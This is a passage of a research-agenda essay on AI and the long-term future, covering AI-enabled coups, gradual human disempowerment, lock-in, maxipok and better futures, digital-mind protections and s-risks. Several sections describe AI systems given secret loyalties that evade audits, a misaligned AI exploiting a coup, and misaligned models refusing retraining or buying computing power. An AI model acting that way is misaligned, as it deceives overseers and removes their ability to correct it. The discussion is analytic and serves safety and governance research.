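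A company could begin with a small experiment on its current models. It would offer some of them a modest reward for reporting their own mistakes, and offer the others nothing. The reward might be telling a staff member about the model's objections to a task. Researchers would plant opportunities to cheat so they could tell true reports from false ones. If the offer produced many more true reports and few extra false ones, it would be worth trying on more capable systems. Current models may just be imitating how a person would respond to such an offer, so researchers would learn more from a good result about how to design a deal than about whether a dangerous system would accept it.

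## Open questions about concentrated power and lost human influence

If engineers solve alignment, nobody will have to bargain with AI systems, but somebody will still control them, and most people could end up with little say over how they live.

Most people could lose their influence in three ways. A small group could use AI to seize power illegally. The owners of AI could legally become so rich that they control most of what matters. Or people could hand one task after another to AI until they have little influence left, without anyone intending it. Each danger calls for its own precautions. Better protection against coups, for example, would not stop a company from legally buying up most of a country.

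### Why rulers have needed other people

A dictator who wants to arrest a million people needs police to make the arrests, clerks to keep the records and taxpayers to cover the cost, and any of them can refuse, leak or go slow. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes this reluctance as a crucial check on power. In one of its examples, the US attorney general resigned in 1973 rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, as Nixon had ordered.

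A coup can succeed with very few soldiers if the others stand aside. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Other units may hold back because they fear bloodshed, don't know what is happening or think the coup has already succeeded. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

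Rulers' dependence on people also affects how they govern over the long run, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains. A government funded by taxes on skilled workers has a reason to educate them, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to give ordinary people political rights. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them.

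If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, a ruler would need almost nobody. Rulers wouldn't necessarily become cruel, because law and custom can protect people who produce little, as they do for pensioners in many countries. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and no country has tested whether the same protections would last if nobody's work mattered.

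### How a small group could seize power

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for human supporters.

The simplest way AI could concentrate power is through open loyalty to a leader. During a crisis with a rival country, an army might replace soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the president, without specifying which takes priority. The president could later order the robots to surround the legislature, using a legal argument that his own AI advisers had designed to convince them. The robots might accept the argument even if human soldiers could recognise it as a trick.

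AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. If AI did all of a company's research, the chief executive could tell it to make the next generation of systems loyal to him. Each generation could then do the same to the next, and an army might eventually buy weapons that these systems had designed. The army's inspectors might test the weapons carefully and find nothing, because the tampering took place years earlier and no human employee saw it.

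Finally, a few people with far better AI than everyone else could use it to hack an automated army or build their own. Today, a private army needs thousands of workers, any of whom might report it, but automated factories could make weapons without them.

AI may spread too widely for power to become concentrated. Four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance also falls by about two-thirds a year, so smaller developers can copy what the leaders did a year or two before. Davidson and colleagues take this possibility seriously but think concentration is more likely. Staying at the frontier gets about 2.5 times as expensive each year, and a short lead could become much more valuable once AI does AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months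 of fully automated research would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A rival four months behind would then be using very outdated systems.

Competition between companies doesn't spread power within them. With five equally good AI companies, each chief executive could still demand access to a model without safeguards or monitoring.

Davidson and his co-authors examine the opportunity to seize power but make no claim about how many leaders would want to, so they give no probability of a coup. They do suggest that many leaders would try only if it happened to be easy, which is a reason to put obstacles in place early.

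### How a lead could grow within the law

For over a century, workers have received around 60% of American GDP. If AI replaced most of them, that income would go mainly to the owners of capital and land, which are distributed much more unequally than income is today.

Suppose workers earn 60 units of income and owners earn 40. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, while the workers' share falls to 10%. Workers now earn 100, so they are better off, but owners earn 900. Owners used to earn two-thirds as much as workers and now earn nine times as much, which they can spend on newspapers, political campaigns and land.

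Davidson and his co-authors mention that a company with an AI monopoly could reinvest more than everyone else, grow faster than the rest of its country's economy, and eventually buy most of the country's resources without breaking a law. They don't judge how likely this is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show with a toy model why even a small lead could matter. In ordinary exponential growth, if two economies follow the same path and one started earlier, it stays ahead by the same ratio forever. This changes if growth itself keeps speeding up. Let an economy's size at time *t* be

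*E*(*t*) = *e*<sup>*t*<sup>*n*</sup></sup>, with *n* greater than 1

If the leader is further along the same curve by an amount of time *c*, the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's is

*R*(*t*) = *e*<sup>(*t* + *c*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *t*<sup>*n*</sup></sup>

With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the exponent is 2*t* + 1, and the ratio grows very quickly:

| Time | Follower's size | Leader's size | Leader's size relative to follower's | Leader's share of the total |
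|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 times | 95% |
| 2 | 55 | 8,100 | about 150 times | 99% |

The follower always reaches the leader's present size exactly one unit of time later. But by then the leader has moved much further ahead.

The result depends heavily on the size of the lead. If the follower could halve the lead, perhaps by copying the leader's technology, the leader would be only about 9.5 times as large as the follower at time 2. Economists could contribute a lot by estimating how quickly AI-driven productivity gains spread to competitors. The acceleration must also end at some point. A follower could catch up once the leader ran short of land, energy or materials, unless the leader had already claimed the resources the follower needed, including those in space.

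Governments can tax a company or break it up, but they might act too late to stop one from getting so far ahead, or not act at all. Complex antitrust cases often take years, and American law allows a monopoly that hasn't behaved anti-competitively. The company could also hide its size behind subsidiaries and lobby against new laws, which are often easier to block than to pass. In the toy model, one unit of delay lets a lead grow from 20-fold to 150-fold.

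The company would still depend on the state to enforce its property rights, so it would eventually have to win over the government or be able to resist it. A lawful concentration of power can therefore create the means for a coup. One scenario by Davidson and his co-authors ends with a company that is about to be broken up ordering its robots to build an army of drones.

### How people could lose influence without anyone taking it

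Kulveit and his co-authors describe how people could lose influence without anyone trying to take it from them. For example, a bank that uses AI to approve loans in seconds takes customers from a bank where they wait a week for a manager's decision. The slower bank then switches to AI as well. Both stop training young loan officers, so after some years few people could do the work even if the banks wanted them to.

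Governments face similar pressure. A ministry might use AI to write better rules more quickly, until the rules are so complicated that neither ministers nor voters can understand them without AI. Culture could change too. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one however much it harmed people.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, firms that profit from replacing people with AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more people. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this loss of human influence as unintentional and spread across many agents, and recommends managing it mainly by shaping how society adopts AI and making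 sure people can still meet their needs.

In the milder version of lost human influence, people are comfortable but can no longer steer the economy or the state. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and his co-authors think this could end in extinction. That is a much stronger claim than that people would lose influence, because they would have to remain unable to respond even after the harm had become obvious.

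The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People organise, vote, strike and fight, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, fear of being replaced by AI might cause a political upheaval long before AI could replace most people. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

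Kulveit and his co-authors partly answer this by arguing that a firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't, so resistance works badly unless many countries join in. They cite the political scientist MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Jedlička is right that smooth decline is only one possibility, but his historical examples mainly illustrate possible patterns and don't show that resistance would succeed. Conflict could even make matters worse by giving a government an excuse to deploy loyal AI quickly. The important question is whether people would organise before they lost their bargaining power, because a strike is useless once the employer doesn't need the strikers. Labour historians could help by checking when workers in industries such as shipping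 won lasting protection from automation, and how much employers still needed them at the time.

### What could make the result permanent

Tyrannies have usually ended because the ruler died, supporters changed their minds, the people rebelled or another country intervened. AI could weaken all of these checks.

With automated police and surveillance, a ruler would have much less to fear from a rebellion. He could also save a perfectly loyal AI model and regularly replace the systems in use with copies of it. A political party can't copy its members, and their children may not share their views. The same model could keep enforcing the ruler's wishes after his death.

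MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two governments could build a treaty into their automated armies, so that neither could break it even if both came to regret it. This would be very useful for arms control. But if the treaty forbade each side from interfering in the other's affairs, it could also prevent one government from removing a dictator in the other country, even when no one else was still able to.

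It is unclear how long a regime that relied on a saved AI model to preserve its rules could stay competent. A model saved in 2035 might understand little about the world of 2085, and updating its knowledge could also change its values. Researchers could study this on a small scale by giving a model strict rules, updating its knowledge many times and checking whether it still applied the rules in the same way. If its values drifted even when researchers tried to preserve them, permanent lock-in would be harder to achieve. If its values stayed stable, that would be encouraging for alignment, but it would also make a lasting dictatorship more plausible.

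### Which checks depend on human work

Protecting a check on power requires knowing whose work it depends on. The table gives examples and replacements, most of them untested.

| Check on power | How AI could weaken it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers refuse an illegal order | Robots obey one commander | Several officials must approve major orders |
| Officials refuse or leak | AI does their jobs | Courts and legislators can read the AI's records |
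| Company staff report wrongdoing | AI does the research | Outside auditors, and separate human teams for each stage |
| Workers strike | AI keeps everything running | Nothing obvious |
| The state needs taxpayers | Tax comes from AI profits | Payments that a government can't easily cut |

Elections depend less directly on labour, since an unemployed person's vote still counts. But they still need people to count the votes and make a defeated president leave office. Political scientists could examine failed attempts to seize power, identify whose refusal to cooperate mattered, and ask whether AI will soon do those people's jobs. This would help governments decide which jobs to reserve for people.

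People would also need warning signs that they are losing influence. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They also suggest tracking how complicated laws become and how much courts and security forces use AI.

These figures could mislead, because AI can either strengthen people or replace them. A count of AI-drafted laws would treat a minister who rewrites half of the AI's draft the same as one who signs it unread, although the first has gained influence and the second has lost it. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell these cases apart among their open questions. One possible test is to plant harmless errors in drafts and see how many the officials catch. If they caught nine in ten last year and three in ten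 this year, they are probably no longer making the decisions.

Wages are a poor warning sign of lost human influence. Kulveit and his co-authors include a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow and then collapse before AI can do every task. Rising wages could therefore reassure people just when they ought to be securing other sources of influence.

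### When redistribution would be enough

If the only aim is to keep people comfortable, redistribution could work very well. In the earlier example, a 20% tax on the owners' income would raise 180. With their wages of 100, workers would then have 280, more than four times their original 60. The payments would have to rise with the price of necessities, because AI-run businesses might make land and energy much more expensive.

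Keeping people influential is harder. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that if everyone lives on government payments, the state gains power over citizens just as it stops needing their taxes. A government could threaten to stop paying its opponents, who would have no job to fall back on.

Giving people shares in AI companies might make them less dependent on the government of the day. But property doesn't guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and his co-authors cite England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A government that no longer feared its citizens could also confiscate their shares.

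Some of the evidence from oil states is encouraging. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that redistribution is more likely to be enough if courts, elections and civilian control of the army are strong before the new money arrives. Researchers could test this by comparing countries that built such institutions before becoming rich from oil with countries that became rich first. Oil production still needs some workers, and oil states still need human soldiers, so their success might not carry over to AI.

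### Safeguards against companies and governments alike

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties into AI. They also recommend that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy from several suppliers. Using several suppliers would achieve little if they all used one company's AI to design their weapons.

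Auditors could look for secret loyalties, but they would need good access. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden aim, while teams that could examine its training data succeeded. If a law lets auditors test only the finished model, they might therefore miss a secret loyalty.

Companies and governments can check each other to some extent. A government can inspect a company, and a company's contract can forbid the government from using the company's AI against political opponents. But if the AI may refuse unlawful orders, the company could gain power over the state by deciding which orders count as unlawful. If the government can overrule the AI, the safeguard fails when a president stages a coup.

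Lawyers could study who should decide such a dispute. An AI system might wait for a court's ruling, for example, but an army that waits may let a coup succeed, as in Ghana. A better rule might require military AI to protect the legislature and the courts while it waits, and to take no other action. Lawyers and officers could test different rules in a simulated constitutional crisis, with one team looking for loopholes.

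Some safeguards could make other dangers worse. Sharing powerful AI widely makes it harder for a small group to dominate, but also gives terrorists more chances to misuse it. Davidson and his co-authors would prefer public access where it is safe, and otherwise access for many people inside the company, its auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. An AI that may refuse orders could also be harder to correct if its judgement is wrong.

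Preventing coups can also make AI safer. A commenter on the online post *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use other people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to pursue them. Strong security and audits for hidden aims help against both dangers, so they are worth doing early even for people who disagree about which is worse.

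### Where other disciplines could add most

Much of the useful economics and political science is older than this debate. Before 2025, economists had modelled how automation affects wages, and political scientists had studied coups, democratic decline and the effects of oil money for decades. In 2025 Davidson and Kulveit and their co-authors applied this work to AI, and Jedlička added ideas from sociology in 2026. Most of this recent work combines existing findings, and there is very little new data on how AI changes people's influence.

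The legal questions seem especially open. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that they were very uncertain which rules would best prevent coups, and that it was unclear how AI should interpret the law when authorities disagree. Constitutional lawyers already know a lot about such disagreements and could make quick progress by drafting contract terms and military rules. These drafts would be more useful to a government than another general warning about concentrated power.

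## Open questions about what outcome to aim for

If nobody seizes power and people keep control of AI, they will still have to decide what to use it for. Choices made soon might affect which future they get, and even the futures in which people survive could differ greatly in value. Making sure that people survive to make that decision may therefore not be enough for now.

### Bostrom's rule and its main premise

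Bostrom proposed the *maxipok* principle in 2002 and restated it in 2013. Under this principle, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe need not kill everyone. If a misaligned AI took over and created a nearly worthless future, the outcome would not be OK even if the AI kept some humans alive.

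Maxipok gives no weight to differences between OK outcomes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, sets out what would justify this. Whatever people do now, almost all likely futures would have to be either nearly worthless or extremely good, a premise MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*. People would also need some ability to make a future in one group more likely than one in the other, and differences within each group would have to be small by comparison. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value.

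The paper gives an example in which maxipok goes wrong. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. The effect of any such choice has two parts:

change in expected value = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (old value without catastrophe) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (change in that value)

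If the future without a world government is worth 1, the government changes expected value by 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05), or −0.04. Under Maxipok, the government is still worth having, because the rule includes only the first term, the gain from lower extinction risk. If the risk of extinction were above 5%, the government would be worth having both by Maxipok and by expected value.

### Whether all good futures are about equally good

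Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best possible path over time. One argument for this is that someone with a billion times today's resources would soon run out of useful things to buy for herself, so if she cared even slightly about doing good, she might spend nearly all the rest on that. Forethought replies that she might have other unlimited wants, such as building ever more temples to her god. A dictator could also make sure he never hears the moral arguments that might change his mind.

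Value may also have a ceiling. By common sense, it would be wrong to give up a world of a hundred billion happy people living in peace on a restored Earth for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. This suggests that such a world is already close to the ceiling. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching floor, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach. If one happy planet nearly reaches the ceiling while suffering keeps adding up across all those stars, even a minuscule chance of the worst case would make extinction look better than survival, contrary to Maxipok.

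A third defence of Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources might be over a thousand times better than nearly all others, which would make any future without them almost worthless. The evidence for this is thin. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness rises only with the logarithm of the light's intensity, and pleasure may work similarly. Forethought is agnostic on this point.

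A better reason to doubt Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. Suppose one group controls 40% of settled space and uses its resources as well as possible, while the others waste theirs. If value adds up across groups, the future achieves 40% of its potential, far from either extreme. Slightly changing the shares would change the total without preventing any catastrophe. The argument requires the shares to last, so it depends on some form of lock-in.

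### Survival multiplied by value

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) reduces the problem to two factors:

expected value of the future = *S* × *F*

*S* is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F* is the average value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, as a fraction of the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means so good that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better.

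In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses 0.8 for *S* and 0.1 for *F*, which he says are close to his own views. These give an expected value of 0.08. Raising *S* by 0.1 increases it to 0.09, while raising *F* by 0.1 increases it to 0.16, a gain eight times as large. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 0.02, the same as raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125.

An *F* of 0.1 is a stronger claim than it sounds, because MacAskill and Moorhouse define amounts of value through gambles in *No Easy Eutopia*, another essay in the series. Someone who accepts 0.1 should be indifferent between a guaranteed future of that value and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse the gamble, perhaps until its chance of success reached 90%. For them *F* is nearer 0.9, and the result reverses, as the table shows.

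| *S* | *F* | Gain from raising *S* by 0.1 | Gain from raising *F* by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0.08 |

Raising the chance of survival, *S*, does more good than raising *F* by the same amount whenever *F* is larger than *S*. In the last row, the average future is worse than nothing, so raising the chance of reaching it does harm. Forethought assumes that *F* is positive.

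Raising *S* by a given amount may not take the same effort as raising *F* by that amount. With MacAskill's figures, work on survival does more good if the effort that would raise *S* by 0.1 would raise *F* by less than 0.0125. This is quite possible, because a single country can stockpile masks or pay for alignment research, whereas rules on AI rights or the use of space need many countries to agree. People also already want to survive, so a government may act once it sees that the danger is real.

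It is also easier to be wrong about what makes the future better. If a reform would change *F* by 0.05 but had a 40% chance of changing it in the wrong direction, it would add only 0.008 on average, less than the 0.01 from raising *S* by 0.1. MacAskill considers the difficulty of improving *F* the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that improving *F* and raising *S* have roughly similar priority.

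The two factors may also be connected. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 0.01. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The future they save is then worth 0.019 on average, about a fifth of the 0.1 they would expect if the two factors were unconnected.

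The online post *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* also points out that the case for reducing existential risk is strongest when the risk is low. If every later century carries a 20% risk and all centuries are equally valuable, raising the chance of surviving this one by 10 percentage points adds the value of about half a century. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, it adds the value of a hundred centuries. But high later risks also reduce the value of permanent improvements to *F*, so they weaken the case for both kinds of long-term work about equally.

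### Ranking the possible outcomes

Karnofsky wanted a way to compare outcomes in more detail than "good" and "bad" allow. The outcomes in *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, his appendix to the list, include a utopia, a dystopia that is about as bad as possible, and a world run by misaligned AI. Others fall in between, such as a vast civilisation whose leaders don't care much about how people fare, or a misaligned AI that leaves humans a small utopia.

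The ranking of possible futures depends heavily on moral views. A small utopia on one planet is excellent if that is nearly as good as a future can get, but it loses nearly all the possible value if value keeps growing with the number of happy lives. Someone mainly concerned with suffering might even prefer an AI that fills space with lifeless machinery to a human civilisation that spreads misery.

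Karnofsky complained in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* that most people pick one ethical system and accept that others have different goals. He hoped for a "win-win" set of values that people who disagree could all act on, with each doing better by their own standards than if they acted separately. Agreeing to act on such values is a kind of *moral trade*.

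For example, suppose two donors both give misaligned AI a value of 0. The hopeful donor puts utopia at 100 and dystopia at −100, and the fearful donor puts them at 10 and −1,000. They can fund three projects:

| Project | Change in chance of utopia | Change in chance of dystopia | Value to hopeful donor | Value to fearful donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +1 point | +0.1 points | 0.90 | −0.90 |
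| Cautious | −0.5 points | −0.1 points | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| Joint | +0.5 points | −0.05 points | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the donors act separately, the hopeful one funds the bold project and the fearful one funds the cautious project. Each partly undoes the other's work, and they gain 0.50 and 0.05 respectively. If both fund the joint project instead, and doubling the money doubles its effect, each gains 1.10. They can do this without agreeing on how bad dystopia is.

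The deal needs trust, because either donor could do better by secretly returning to a favourite project while the other kept to the joint one. Each also has a reason to exaggerate. If the fearful donor claimed to value dystopia at −10,000, the hopeful one might concede more than necessary. Some people reject this approach altogether because their moral views don't allow assigning numbers like these to outcomes.

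A first study could ask people with different moral views to choose between gambles over Karnofsky's outcomes. The researchers could then look for real grants that all the participants prefer to what they would fund separately. If the researchers found several, funders could use the results without waiting for agreement on ethics.

### Viatopia, a place to stop and choose

People who disagree about which future is best might still agree on a good position from which to choose one. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* calls this *viatopia*, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In MacAskill's toy example, the world scores 0.08, far below the 0.5 needed to qualify.

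Forethought suggests aiming for things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war, while keeping many futures possible and helping people think carefully about their values. This is meant to avoid two mistakes. One is trying to design a perfect society, which people usually get wrong in ways their descendants can see. The other is fixing only the most urgent problem, which gives people no way to choose when many huge problems arrive at once, such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow down to become wiser.

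For example, suppose that after superintelligence arrives, countries ban anyone from claiming other star systems for 20 years while a broadly representative assembly debates how to use them. There is a 10% chance that some group seizes power during the debate and wastes everything. Otherwise, the assembly achieves 60% of the best feasible value on average. The plan's expected value is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, so it barely counts as a viatopia. If the chance of a seizure were 20%, the expected value would be 0.48, and the plan would not count.

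Countries could instead divide the stars right away. If a third of the stars went to groups that would use them very well and the other groups wasted theirs, the result would be worth about 0.33 at most. The ban is better even with a 20% chance of a seizure, but much of its advantage depends on security during the debate. Making the society more secure might also make it less open to new ideas.

Nobody has reliable figures for any of this, so researchers would need simpler tests. They could ask whether people who lose a major vote can still reverse it 20 years later, or whether one company could end the debate on its own. One reader of Forethought's essay doubted that any "we" could have such a debate, arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to, and that even the more thoughtful ones disagree about almost everything. That is a serious problem for any plan that relies on consensus.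 A viatopia might depend less on agreement than on rules that let people with different aims live together.

### What people might owe digital minds

In many possible futures, digital minds far outnumber humans. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society with trillions of AI beings would look like.

No one knows whether an AI system can feel anything. A chatbot's claim to be in pain is weak evidence, because it learned to write from people who do feel pain, and its developer could train it to deny being in pain. It would also be hard to measure how much a digital mind gains or loses. For example, engineers might build a being that wants some wonderful new kind of life far more than it wants the best life a human has today. Forethought points out that this could mean the being would get far more satisfaction from the new life than a human would,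 or only that it would get less than a human does from a good human life.

Counting AI experiences is also difficult. A thousand identical copies of a miserable program might have a thousand miserable experiences, or they might in some sense share one. The problem could be large even if AI suffering is unlikely. If there is a 1% chance that a kind of AI can suffer, and a company runs a billion of them in bad conditions, the expected number of victims is ten million.

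Some early decisions about the legal status of AI systems could be hard to reverse. If the law treats them purely as property, companies that depend on their labour will have a strong interest in keeping it that way. Giving every system a vote would let someone create a million voters by copying one system. A law could avoid both mistakes by granting a few limited protections and expiring after ten years unless legislators renew it.

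Whether a protection interferes with safety depends on its details:

| Protection | Possible benefit to the AI | Cost to safety |
|---|---|---|
| It can end abusive conversations | Less distress | Small, if it can't end a safety test |
| The developer stores old models | They might run again | Small, if nobody can steal them |
| Researchers may not deceive it | Fairer treatment | Tests become easier to recognise |
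| It must agree to retraining | Keeps its own aims | A misaligned system could refuse |
| It can own money | Some independence | A misaligned system could buy computing power |

Storing old models or letting models leave abusive conversations has few downsides, so a company can do either without first settling whether models are conscious. Requiring a model's consent to retraining is much riskier, because a misaligned model would have strong reasons to refuse. Safety researchers and philosophers could draw up a longer table of such protections together and estimate the downsides of each by trying it on current models. Most details can wait, but rules that would be hard to repeal need study before anyone adopts them.

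### How suffering could reach a vast scale

Companies might run digital workers in misery simply because it is cheaper. The main danger here is indifference, so better evidence about which systems can suffer would help a lot.

Conflict between AI systems is a different danger. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk was largely about how advanced AI systems might fail to cooperate, and how that could lead to enormous harm. For example, two systems negotiating for rival countries might each commit irreversibly to never backing down. If each does this before learning of the other's commitment, neither can avoid the fight.

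One system might also threaten to create suffering unless another gives it resources. Suppose it demands 10 units and it would cost 1 unit to carry out the threat. If it always follows through, and the target gives in with probability *q*, making the threat is worth

10*q* − (1 − *q*)

This is positive whenever *q* is above about 9%. A target that refuses to give in nine times out of ten would therefore still attract threats, and most of those threats would end in suffering.

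Some s-risk researchers have proposed giving AI systems a *surrogate goal* to make threats less harmful. A system might be designed to respond to a threat against a worthless digital token exactly as it would to a threat of torture. An extorter could then threaten the token, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. This only works if the extorter knows about the design and has no reason to prefer threatening torture, and if the design doesn't make the system easier to extort.

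Aligning AI doesn't remove this danger, because an AI that cares deeply about people can be blackmailed with threats to make them suffer. Such threats wouldn't work on an AI that doesn't care about people.

The weight that people give to suffering can change the whole survival calculation. In a footnote to the collected essays, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, reports a draft estimate that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. Suppose *F* is 0.1 apart from a 1% chance of a future with as much suffering as the best feasible future has happiness. With a weight of 4, *F* falls to about 0.06. With a weight of 10 it is

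0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 10 = −0.001

The 1% chance then cancels everything good, and work on survival alone achieves nothing.

MacAskill nevertheless suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones. He also notes that s-risks are hard to reduce, and that many people who work on them have concluded they are "clueless" about what would help. The Center on Long-Term Risk's "strategic readiness" agenda, judging by its name, is about preparing to act once it becomes clearer what to do.

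Finnveden's project ideas include backup plans in case alignment fails. Some misaligned systems would be worse than others, so developers could try to remove the traits that would do the most harm, such as spite, and encourage a willingness to compromise. Hardly anyone works on this. Forethought says there is only a tiny amount of interest in making the future under a misaligned AI somewhat better, even if that AI kills everyone.

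Researchers could begin by training one group of current models on games where one player's loss is another's gain, and another group on games where both can win. They would then offer every model the chance to give up 1 point to take 3 away from a rival, when this wouldn't help it win. If the first group accepted far more often, developers would have a reason to avoid some kinds of training. The experiment would be inexpensive, though the result might not carry over to much more capable systems.

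### The case for putting survival first

In a comment on *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, a reader made the fair point that Bostrom had called the maxipok principle a rule of thumb at best. A rule of thumb can be useful without being true, so the principle should be judged by how many people would do better by following another one. An official can often tell whether a policy makes a deadly pandemic less likely, but she would find it much harder to tell whether the policy improves a civilisation's values in a million years, and easier to fool herself about it.

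The survival calculation also leaves out most of what people care about, including their own lives and their children's. Suppose the survival of people now alive is itself worth *c*, on the scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. Raising *S* by 0.1 in MacAskill's example then adds 0.1 × (0.1 + *c*), which equals the 0.08 from raising *F* when *c* is 0.7. Someone who thinks mainly about the far future would call 0.7 absurdly high, but it may be too low for someone who thinks mainly about people alive today.

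Survivors can also correct their mistakes. This is a strong argument for prioritizing survival if people will be able to change course for a long time. It is much weaker if a few decisions this century settle who controls AI and space, because survivors may then have no chance to correct those mistakes.

Forethought offers a stranger argument against putting survival first. If humans died out but other species survived, it thinks another species would probably develop a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable, so the loss might be smaller than it seems. This argument depends on guesses about evolution over hundreds of millions of years, and it doesn't reduce the loss to people alive today. It also doesn't apply if a misaligned AI takes control of the planet.

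A more basic objection is that nobody can estimate *F*. Forethought considers values from 0.01 to 0.5 reasonable. Across its range of estimates, an increase in *F* is worth between 1.3 and 99 times as much as an equal increase in *S*. MacAskill and Moorhouse model the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between 0 and 1. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth 10<sup>−20</sup> of the best. Work on *F*, however hard, would then be astronomically more important than work on survival. A model that can produce such a number is a poor basis for moving money away from survival. The post also objects that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing.

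In 2025 Forethought guessed that work on *F* was 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival. Its page on MacAskill lists several papers by him from early 2026, on subjects such as the character of AI systems and whether people would pay for moral goods that benefit everyone. These papers are progress, but they come from the group that made the original argument. Someone who doubts the framework could contribute a lot by finding out which of its conclusions hold without it.

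Some proposals would probably help whether *F* is 0.01 or 0.5. For example, Forethought suggests that major treaties on digital minds and space include clauses requiring countries to renew the treaties. If a treaty expires after 20 years unless it is renewed, people get a chance to fix mistakes, and nobody today needs to know what the best future looks like.

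## How a researcher can choose a question

Before choosing a question, a researcher should ask whether an answer would change what anybody does and whether anyone can answer it. A lawyer could draft a renewal clause for a treaty in a few weeks, but working out how people should treat digital minds could take decades, and nobody knows whether it is possible at all.

### Whether anyone can answer such questions

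Some very broad questions have useful answers. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall asked how likely a natural disaster is to wipe out humanity. According to Sandberg, they used fossil evidence to set an upper limit on the risk. A simple version of the argument starts from the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. If the risk had been one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in 500 million, so the true risk is probably much lower.

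Only a species that survived can ask the question, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Humanity Institute had studied this kind of bias for years, so the researchers knew they had to allow for it. They made a strong case that human activity creates more of the risk than nature does. A funder who accepts this has a reason to spend more on reducing the risk from engineered pandemics than from volcanoes.

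That question had a numerical answer and a long fossil record to draw on, but the question of whether a longer American lead over China would make the world safer has neither. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser warns that it is very hard to do strategy research that is probably correct, persuades other people and is thorough enough to act on. A minister will ignore a correct argument that she doesn't believe, and a persuasive but wrong study may do more damage than no study.

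### The record of influence

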